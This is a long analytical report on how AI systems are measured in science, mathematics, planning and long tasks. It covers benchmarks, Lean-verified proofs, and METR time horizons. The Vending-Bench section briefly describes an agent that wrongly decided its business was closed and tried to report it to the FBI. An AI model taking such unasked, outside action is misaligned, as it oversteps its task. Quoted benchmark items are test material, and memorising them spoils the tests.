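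When Epoch AI introduced Tier 4 in mid-2025, it suggested that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected version in June 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. The Chinese outlet QbitAI had by then reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, which is consistent with solving 40 of the 41 unpublished problems. The model later solved the last one, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The correction can explain only a small part of this rise.

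### FrontierScience

In *FrontierScience*, Wang, Lin and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tried to bring the exam format closer to research with two sets of questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Former olympiad medallists and national team coaches wrote the 100 Olympiad questions, which have short answers. Professors, postdoctoral researchers and doctoral candidates wrote the 60 Research questions, each a part of a research problem that should take a specialist at least three to five hours. GPT-5 marks the Research answers against a ten-point rubric, and seven points count as a success.

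In the first results, GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the Olympiad set and Gemini 3 Pro scored 76%. On the Research set, GPT-5.2 scored 25% and GPT-5 tied for first place. Stronger models have appeared since, so these scores are a poor guide to what the best systems can do now.

The 25% score is also hard to interpret. Because of the pass mark, a model that earned six points on every question would score zero. With only 60 questions, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way. GPT-5 also marked its own answers, although Wang and colleagues say that the marks of AI and human graders did not differ meaningfully. They expect the test to be biased against OpenAI's models, because they discarded or changed questions that those models answered well. They point out that the questions are so specialised that each might need experts from its own subfield. They did not measure a human baseline,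 so nobody knows whether a good physicist would score above or below 25% on other physicists' problems.

### What a sample question requires

In one published Olympiad question, two bodies circle their common centre of mass, a distance R apart, and the second has a small share α of the total mass. Solvers must find the point on the line through both bodies, beyond the first, where a third, very light body would keep its position relative to them.

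The solver has to work out the speed of rotation from the gravity between the two bodies, and then find where their combined pull on the third is just enough to hold it in its circle. If u is its distance from the centre of mass, in units of R, the condition is

u = (1 − α)/(u − α)² + α/(u + 1 − α)²

When α = 0, the solution is u = 1. Substituting u = 1 + δ and keeping only first-order terms in δ and α gives 3δ = 5α/4, so the distance is R(1 + 5α/12). Deriving this takes sound physics and careful algebra, but a model could also reach the right answer from memory, because the point is well known in astronomy as the third Lagrange point and textbooks give the same approximation.

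One sample question from Humanity's Last Exam asks how many paired tendons are supported by a small bone in a hummingbird's tail. Because the answer can't be calculated, knowing it requires dissecting the bird or reading the work of someone who has. A guess might still be right, since the answer is a small whole number.

### From exam scores to scientific ability

Students taking an exam are given a question that is known to have an answer, and they are finished once they have answered it. A scientist has to find a question worth asking, may spend years on one that existing methods cannot answer, and must then decide what to do with the result. The wording of an exam question also reveals part of the solution. In the Lagrange problem, the solver is told to keep only the first power of α and so knows which approximation will work, but choosing the approximation is often the harder part of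 research. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their test measures little of a scientist's ability to propose new directions, and Phan and colleagues write that high accuracy on their exam would not by itself suggest that a model can do research on its own.

Some tests use open questions, which have no known answer. FrontierMath has a separate collection of unsolved research problems that working mathematicians contributed, and *OpenProblemBench* (2026) covers open problems in the theoretical sciences. In both cases, people still choose the problems.

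But broad knowledge and reliable derivation are part of expertise. *OpenProblemBench* calls what the older exams measure "demanding prerequisites for research", and a chemist who could not predict how a molecule reacts would not get far with an original idea about it. Researchers spend much of their time on smaller problems that have answers, and a system that solves them quickly is useful even if somebody else chose the direction. Breadth is useful too, because a method from one field sometimes solves a problem in another, and few people could do well in all three of GPQA's sciences.

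Exam results are a better guide to people than to models. A student who does very well in physics usually also understands what a supervisor wants and notices when a result makes no sense, so an exam can predict fairly well who will become a good researcher without testing these abilities. A model may have the knowledge but lack these abilities. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. This is one writer's impression, but the combination would be unusual in a person with comparable exam results.

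A high score on hard questions does not establish reliability on easy ones either. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 544 prompts that people find simple. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right on every repeated attempt and every closely related version of the same task. Most of the wrong answers involved images, so models may be more reliable on written derivations than these scores suggest. Still, a system that gets each step right 97% of the time would complete a 20-step argument without a mistake only about 54% of the time, assuming its errors are independent and it never catches them.

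## Unsolved mathematical problems

A model cannot have memorised the solution to an open problem, and a correct solution is itself a contribution to mathematics. But because there is no answer key, someone has to check that the proof is correct and new and that the result matters, and a proof can pass one of these checks and fail another.

### What Lean verifies

Journals traditionally check a proof by sending it to specialists, who read it until they are convinced or find a gap. After Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, twelve referees worked on it for four years and were still only "99%" sure it was correct, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*. Hales then spent over a decade on a version that a computer could check.

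Most mathematicians who check proofs by computer today use Lean, a programming language that Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. They write both the theorem and the proof as code. One part of Lean translates the code into elementary logical steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The kernel may have bugs, but programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

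The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement is the one the author intended. For example, Lean's natural numbers include no negatives, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A carelessly formalized conjecture about n − 5 could therefore be easy to prove for reasons unrelated to the real problem. Sometimes the original wording is also ambiguous. One problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős concerns the "density" of a set of numbers, which has several definitions. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, reports that an AI agent disproved the conjecture under one definition and proved it under another, and that it remains open under a third. Once a statement is agreed, software can confirm that a proof addresses it. Comparator, a tool from Lean's developers, compiles a trusted copy of the statement separately and rejects any proof that changes it or adds an axiom.

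### Solutions that were already known

Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Bloom objected that this badly misrepresented what had happened. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems, which his site listed as "open" only because he knew of no solution. Weil deleted the post. GPT-5 had not proved anything new, but its search was useful because Bloom had missed the papers.

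Partial borrowing is harder to detect. In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* and said in its first press release that there had been no progress on the main results for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. Lean could not have caught this, because it checks whether a proof is valid, not where the ideas came from. The borrowing does not make the results worthless, since human solutions also often combine known techniques. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that experts may need a long time to work out which ideas are new.

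### First Proof

The organisers of First Proof avoid these difficulties by using problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but not published. They therefore know that each problem has a solution and how hard it was to find. OpenAI tried all ten problems of the first round with an internal model, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that the mathematicians had needed years to solve at least a couple of them.

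In the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves. Thirty expert referees reviewed the 39 submissions without knowing who or what had written them, with two or three referees reading each one. They judged novelty, exposition and citations as well as correctness, and could ask for revisions to a proof that Lean would have rejected. Adamczewski and Bloom report that at least one submission passed for seven of the ten problems. That figure combines all four systems, so the best single system may have solved fewer. The problems also had short proofs, unlike many important problems.

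### FrontierMath Erdős

For Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom selected 68 conjectures from 652 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026. He chose the ones he considered most difficult and interesting, and included a conjecture only if a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The systems had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with $300 and 72 hours of working time. They could consult an offline collection of papers but not the internet.

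A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra also solved a third conjecture in this run, but Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it because it cost $405. With so few successes, Astra's true success rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 10%.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports further attempts by Astra, with larger budgets and varied harnesses. Across all attempts, Astra solved five conjectures at least once.

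| Conjecture, in simplified form | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: If all subsets of n whole numbers have different sums, the largest number is at least a fixed fraction of 2ⁿ | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74: Some graph needs infinitely many colours although its finite parts are almost two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126: The sums of pairs from any n numbers involve far more than log n different primes | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
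| 548: A graph with enough edges contains every tree of a given size | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571: Every fraction from 1 up to 2 describes how fast the number of edges can grow when some two-colourable pattern is forbidden | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra tried 61 conjectures more than once, and 14 of those 192 attempts succeeded. Ten of the successes were on conjectures 74 and 126, so its results on those two were clearly not luck. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per conjecture solved.

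Conjecture 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 meet its condition, since no two subsets have the same sum, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. If the largest of the n numbers is N, all 2ⁿ sums lie between 0 and nN, so

nN + 1 ≥ 2ⁿ

and N cannot be much smaller than 2ⁿ/n. Erdős asked whether N must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that it need not be, because for any fraction, however small, there are sets whose largest number is smaller still. Bloom later reworked the argument in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), which he found more natural.

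The benchmark may understate mathematical ability, because a model can find a proof but run out of money while writing it in Lean. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in an 18-page proof. The later Lean version took 1.2 million lines because it had to derive a deep result missing from Lean's standard library. But formalisation is becoming easier. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reports that Claude formalised the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, a task Anthropic had expected to take years.

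### OpenAI's October manuscripts

People and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from manuscripts that an unreleased OpenAI model had written and OpenAI had published earlier that month. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* counts 722 manuscripts, Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* counts 719, and Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* counts 706 significant results.

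Anyone can recheck the results that come with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. At First Proof's rate of thirty referees for 39 submissions, reviewing all 722 manuscripts would require about 555 referees. The number of manuscripts is also a poor measure of their importance. Bloom regards many of the Erdős problems that AI solved earlier as obscure, and says their solutions needed only small changes to known techniques. But he calls the solutions to three famous ones, including the unit distance conjecture, a "watershed moment".

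The number of failures matters too. OpenAI said it had spent less than $2,000 on each of its ten August results, but Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that it did not disclose how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. A system that solves ten problems out of twenty is far better than one that solves ten out of a thousand, but a company could announce either result in the same way.

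### The Navier–Stokes claim

In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a much more famous result. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid's velocity u changes over time:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here p is the pressure, ν the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f an outside force. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for each of seven Millennium Prize Problems, asks for a proof of any one of four statements. Proving A or B would show that, without an outside force, a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth. Proving C or D would show that, for some smooth starting flow and smooth force, the flow does not stay smooth.

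OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to prove statements C and D of the problem. In its solution, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and creates a shrinking vortex whose speed becomes infinite in finite time, while its energy stays finite. This does not disprove statements A and B, which exclude outside forces, and many mathematicians care most about the version without a force.

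About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and produced roughly 130 billion tokens. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours for the Lean version. An OpenAI researcher estimated the cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. OpenAI's staff guided the search. They first assigned agents to all the open Millennium problems, then moved them to this one when it looked promising, and passed useful ideas between groups.

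De Moura told Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that outsiders had checked the proof with their own software and it passed. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that he was thrilled it was solved. He called Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. They had developed the method of combining infinitely many smooth flows into a singular one, but had not managed to keep the force smooth.

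The origins of the proof are disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, suggested that OpenAI had benefited from work the two did using its models. OpenAI denies having seen that work, but says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. A useful idea might have leaked even when a complete answer cannot have.

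In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster claimed to have proved that solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations can break down without any outside force. Nobody outside the team had checked the proof when Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* appeared. Faisal (2026), in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*, reports that a numerical calculation essential to the proof was still unpublished.

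### The Riemann hypothesis

On the same day, 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lie on one particular line. He had connected this function to the distribution of prime numbers. If the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to a given number strays as little as possible from its expected value.

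The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis consists of 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Alpöge took the formal statement unchanged from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had already vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proved this exact statement, and several independent checkers accepted it. These checks are unusually strong evidence that the proof is correct. The Clay institute still lists the problem as unsolved, because its rules require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

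Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version he understood, and Claude then supplied key steps that he admits he has not yet mastered (Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*). Most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, so much of a proof's value lies in ideas they can use elsewhere. According to Understanding AI, this proof is too long and rough for anyone to judge yet whether it contains such ideas.

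### Comparison with top mathematicians

Open problems are a biased basis for comparing people with AI, although a mathematician who proved the Riemann hypothesis would rank among the best in the world on that result alone. Suppose people and an AI can each solve 90% of all problems, independently of each other. The problems people have solved are no longer open. On the remaining 10%, people score zero by definition and the AI scores 90%, although the two are equally able. First Proof has the opposite bias, because its contributors had solved every problem before the AI systems tried them. Neither test measures how often a leading mathematician would solve new problems given the same time and money as the AI.

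Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, has pointed out that people announce AI successes but not failures. Nobody counts mathematicians' failed attempts either, although many specialists had spent years on these problems. Still, the results show that the best systems can prove some conjectures that had defeated excellent mathematicians, sometimes without human help. FrontierMath Erdős suggests that such success was still rare in September for a model working alone with a $300 budget.

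People had stated the conjectures behind all of these results. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it much harder to discover the right statement than to prove it. Building a theory also means choosing definitions and deciding which questions belong together, and neither Lean nor a fixed list of problems tests this. The Navier–Stokes proof depended on a line of research that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had pursued when most specialists favoured computer simulations. Tao fears that researchers will now hide promising directions like this one. In a comment that Willison reproduces, he says that even a rumour can trigger a massive AI effort that flattens a problem before the original project reaches its potential.

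## Planning and long tasks

The agents in FrontierMath Erdős could work on each conjecture for up to 72 hours, so they had to decide what to try next and when to abandon an approach. Scientists and politicians make such decisions over months and years. Computer scientists have for decades studied a much simpler version, which they call planning, where the rules never change and software can check every answer. In some more recent tests, the player has to discover the rules, and in others the task would take a skilled person several days.

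### Planning in the strict sense

A planning problem has a starting state, a set of allowed actions and a goal. A plan is a sequence of actions that turns the starting state into one that satisfies the goal. In Blocksworld, the standard example, the state is an arrangement of blocks on a table. The only action is to move a block that has nothing on top of it, either onto the table or onto another such block.

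Suppose that block C sits on block A, with B beside them on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. The shortest plan is to move C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. The two halves of the goal interfere with each other. A planner that starts by getting A onto B has to take it off again before it can move B, and one that starts by putting B onto C buries A under two blocks.

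Three blocks have 13 possible arrangements, five have 501 and ten have almost 59 million, so a program can't just try everything. But a planner can always reach the goal by putting every block on the table and then building the goal from the bottom up, which takes at most two moves per block. This plan may be longer than necessary, but most tests accept any valid plan because finding the shortest one is much harder.

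Researchers usually write these problems in a formal language called PDDL, listing the objects, the actions, and each action's conditions and effects. A classical planner is a program that searches for a plan using only this description. Another program then follows the plan step by step and rejects it if any step breaks a rule.

### Language models against classical planners

Language models did badly on the small planning problems in PlanBench, a benchmark from 2022. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reports that the best ordinary language model tested, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. The classical planner Fast Downward solved all of them almost instantly.

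The researchers also disguised the problems by changing the names while leaving the logic intact. This doesn't affect a classical planner, which never uses the meaning of a name, but the language models did far worse. GPT-4 solved only 10% of the disguised problems, even when the prompt explained how to translate the names back. A drop this large suggests that the models relied heavily on familiar words. It does not by itself prove that they were only repeating plans from their training data, since people would probably find the disguised version harder too.

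Results about a year later were very different. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains from a 2023 planning competition. Besides Blocksworld, the domains include elevator scheduling and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The problems are also far larger. PlanBench has at most five blocks, while some of the new problems have up to 477.

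The language models had one attempt per problem and no tools. They were compared with LAMA, a classical planner often used as a baseline, and two winners of the 2023 competition, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu. Each classical planner had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per problem.

| System | Kind | Solved, of 360 | Solved with disguised names |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | Classical planner | 204 | 204 |
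| DecStar | Classical planner | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu | Classical planner | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-4.1 | Language model | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Language model | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | Language model | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Language model | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Language model | 245 | 231 |

GPT-5 matched LAMA in 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model, outperformed both competition winners. With the disguise, GPT-5 still solved a quarter fewer problems, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer.

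Gemini's lead depends on the choice of domains. In Childsnack, which involves making sandwiches for children with allergies, it solved 44 problems and the classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 23. Without that domain, Scorpion Maidu would lead by 211 to 201. Scorpion Maidu also beat Gemini by 31 to 16 in Rovers, which involves coordinating planetary vehicles. The language models did best where a plan repeats the same pattern of actions many times.

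Contamination could still play some part, even though the problems were new. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini's reasoning and found that it often recognised a disguised domain from its structure, for example a grid with boxes to push. It did so in four of the eight domains and never in the other four. Gemini lost seven problems overall in each group. If recognition explained its good results, it should have lost much more in the group where it never identified the domain.

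Long plans are also evidence of how reliably the models work. GPT-5 found a valid elevator plan of 1,729 steps. A system that made a mistake in one step in a thousand would complete a plan of that length less than a fifth of the time. This was only one plan, in a repetitive domain, but in 2023 models failed on plans of a dozen steps.

These results don't compare AI with people. A company with a problem like arranging 477 blocks would use a classical planner rather than a person. The planner often finishes in seconds on a single processor, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory. A language model is more useful when nobody has yet written the problem in a formal language, which is nearly always the case in science and politics.

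### ARC-AGI-3 and unknown rules

The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 gives no formal description of the task. The player sees a small grid of coloured squares and can take a few actions, but receives no instructions and isn't told what counts as winning. It has to experiment, work out what each action does, guess the goal and then plan how to reach it.

The score measures efficiency as well as success. For each level, the organisers divide the number of actions in a human baseline by the number the AI needed, and square the result. An AI that takes 40 actions where the baseline is 20 gets 25% for the level, and one that never finishes gets nothing. An AI that tries actions at random until something works therefore scores very low.

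GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which the foundation uses for every developer's models. It scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context, the text available to a model when it chooses its next action. A game can last for hundreds of actions, and a model that loses its record of an early experiment has to repeat the experiment or guess. Better record-keeping probably explains much of the gap between the two scores.

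If Astra finished every level with the same efficiency, a score of 62.7% would mean it used about 26% more actions than the human baseline. It could also have got this score by matching the baseline on most levels and failing the rest. The 62.7% score is better for comparing developers, while 99.9% is closer to what a user could get from the model with suitable software around it. Neither score shows that Astra learns new rules faster than the best human players, because the scale stops at 100%.

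### How METR measures a time horizon

Results on games and block puzzles are weak evidence of how long a real task an agent can handle. In March 2025, METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, introduced the most influential measure of this, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the estimated length of task that it completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human would need, and the AI itself may take much less.

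*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR assigned lengths to the 228 software tasks in its January 2026 collection. METR timed about four professional software engineers on a typical task. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if two people succeed in one hour and four hours, the length is two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings and used an expert's value instead.

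Each AI then attempts the tasks several times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If p is the AI's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, the curve is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success. The number α is higher for a more capable AI, and β measures how much the odds fall each time the task doubles in length. At p = 0.5 the left-hand side is zero, so the 50% horizon h₅₀ satisfies log₂ h₅₀ = α/β. Substituting this gives

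ln(p/(1 − p)) = β log₂(h₅₀/t)

Two horizons are therefore enough to reconstruct a model's whole curve. In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 3 minutes. (It later lowered the first figure to about 12 hours.) At 80% the odds of success are 4 to 1, so

β = ln 4 / log₂(870/63) ≈ 0.37

with both times in minutes. For a task that takes a person a 40-hour week, the curve then gives

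ln(p/(1 − p)) = 0.37 × log₂(14.5/40) ≈ −0.54

and p is about 37%. The task is nearly three times as long as the 50% horizon, but the chance of success is only 13 percentage points lower.

A curve this shallow also makes high reliability very hard to reach. On the same numbers, the horizon for 99% success is about nine seconds. The formula is not reliable so far from the middle of the data, but the result shows how much the choice of 50% matters. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls 50% a low bar and notes that there are no figures for 95% or 99%. This is a serious limitation for work that nobody will check, but it matters less when someone can easily recognise a failure and do the task another way.

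An AI with a ten-hour horizon has a 50% chance of success on ten-hour tasks overall, but it can do some of them nearly every time and others almost never, so running it again on a task it has failed will often not help. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if the attempts were independent and the fitted curve were right, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts by one AI at one task would be all successes or all failures. The real proportion was 83%.

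### Why the estimates are so uncertain

METR needs both tasks that the AI completes and tasks that it fails to locate the middle of the curve. By early 2026 it was running out of tasks that the AI fails. METR (2026) reports that the January collection had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but that people had been timed on only five of them and the lengths of the rest were estimates.

Understanding AI gives the range for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. With the slope calculated above, the model's chance of completing the 40-hour task could be anywhere from 25% to 57%. The newsletter concludes that nobody could tell whether the rapid progress of those months was real or a statistical accident. METR also warns that it may skip some releases in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its estimates.

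The horizon also compares AI with ordinary professionals. If the best engineers work five times as fast as the people METR timed, a 40-hour task would take them only one working day. METR calculates a task's length by averaging only the successful times, which leaves out people who struggled for a long time and gave up. This makes the hardest tasks look shorter than they are, so in this respect the method may understate what the AI has done.

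### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published a new version with much longer and more open-ended tasks, chosen to learn how far AI could speed up AI research itself. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports on this version, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. By METR's usual standard, "can finish" means succeeding about half the time. By December, Zvi's *AI #197* was calling GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model, so this result may be slightly out of date.

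With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon grows tenfold every year, compared with 3.3-fold at the seven-month doubling time that METR found in 2025. If the faster trend continued, the horizon would grow from a working week to a working year of 48 weeks in about 20 months, while at the slower rate it would take more than three years. Both projections assume that a trend measured on tasks of up to a few days also holds for tasks that take months.

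The lengths of the new tasks are also partly guesswork. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes them as "estimated" to take people far longer than the old ones. Few organisations would pay several engineers to spend weeks on the same exercise. If the estimates for the longest tasks are twice as high as they should be, the newest horizons could also be up to twice as long as they should be. A factor of two is equivalent to 3.6 months of progress.

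### Tasks that need judgement

The more novel part of the update covers judgement tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Accounts of the first task differ slightly. Faisal says that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work. Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models were "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Both can be true if a design can be competent without being one that METR would want to use. Either way, the models have improved but remain far less impressive here than at software.

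The people who judged the designs are among the few specialists in the world who do this kind of work for a living. Their judgment is a fair test of a claim about top scientists, because researchers need ideas that specialists in their own field find useful. A design that they find useless might still be as good as what a typical machine-learning engineer would produce. The philosophy result is harder to interpret because philosophers often disagree about which arguments are good. If the correct scores came from people, a model with different but defensible standards would lose marks.

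The gap may exist because tasks with clear answers suit reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised by the models' weakness on open-ended tasks, which is what one would expect from *AI as Normal Technology*. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, so there may never be a version of the famous chart for tasks that require judgement.

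Companies' records suggest that ordinary work is harder for agents than METR's tasks are. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that agents had a 35% success rate in October on internal research tasks of four to eight hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that METR's method gives 80% horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure.

### Is a longer task harder for an AI?

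The time horizon is useful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with METR's public data on 26 AIs. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI using item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how hard a question is from who answers it correctly. They then compared these estimates with the time each task takes people.

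METR's logistic curve assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises by the same amount with every doubling of the time a human needs to do it. Nguyen and Fithian found that this was roughly true over most of the range, but that difficulty on average barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. One possible reason is that people spend much of a half-hour task reading and typing, which a model does very quickly.

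On METR's chart, an increase from 3 minutes to 30 looks as large as one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that the first is much easier. GPT-4-era models passed through the range from 3 to 30 minutes, so the chart probably overstates part of the progress of those years. When Nguyen and Fithian allowed the curve to bend, it also better predicted success on groups of tasks they had left out of the fitting.

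The critics do not dispute the exponential growth, and their estimates for the strongest AIs are almost the same as METR's. They also calculated a general ability score for each AI without converting difficulty into human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's chart almost perfectly. The chart may therefore be a good record of which AIs are more capable, even where its units are misleading.

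The larger worry is that difficulty may not keep rising steadily with task length beyond about 30 hours, where the data end. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why it should. If month-long tasks are no harder than week-long ones, a small improvement could make AIs seem to leap forward. If they are much harder, progress could appear to stall. METR's new tasks extend into this range, where there is the least evidence that the time a task takes humans is a good measure of its difficulty.

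The link also varies between kinds of work. In a January 2026 note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) reports that horizons are fairly similar in mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer visually. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was only about two minutes. On a set of freelance software jobs that OpenAI tested, a job's price did not correlate with a model's success, although better-paid jobs should generally take longer.

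Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the benchmark tells us almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He relies partly on differences that METR itself lists between its tasks and real work: a program marks every task, no other agents take part, resources are rarely scarce, and few tasks punish a single mistake. A minister negotiating a budget faces the opposite on all four counts. Witkin also objects that the people METR timed were few and unrepresentative. These are good reasons not to apply the horizon to politics or laboratory science, but weaker reasons to dismiss it as a measure of software work, where the same tasks separate weak models from strong ones very clearly.

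### The Remote Labor Index and Vending-Bench

The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released in October 2025, tests AI systems on 240 complete freelance projects that someone has already paid for. The projects come from fields such as architecture, animation and game development, and the median one took a professional 11.5 hours. Human graders compare the AI's result with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version.

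In the first results, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or six out of 240. METR's figures from that period suggest a much higher score. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about three and a half hours, which implies a success rate of about 35% on an 11.5-hour task if its slope was the same as the one calculated for Claude Opus 4.6. That assumption makes the estimate rough, but the difference is far too large for it to explain. Many of the projects depend on video, drawings or three-dimensional models, which the agents of 2025 handled badly. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so the 2.5% doesn't reflect what they can do now, but it does show how poorly time horizons measured on software tasks carried over to other work.

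Vending-Bench, from the company Andon Labs, tests whether an agent can stay consistent over a long period. The agent runs a simulated vending machine, starting with $500. It orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee, and its score is the value of the business at the end. Each step is easy, but it is hard to do thousands of them without losing track of what has already happened.

In the first results, from early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the human baseline. That baseline was one person who played once, for five hours, so it is nearly useless as evidence about human ability. The large variation between runs is more informative. In one, the model wrongly treated its business as closed and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

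A second version simulates a full year. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished it with about $8,000, while Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn around $63,000. This estimate is a more useful comparison than the single human player's result because it shows how much more the best AI could have earned. But the estimate is the developers' own, and nobody has shown that an experienced shopkeeper would come close to it.

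## Complete research projects done by AI agents

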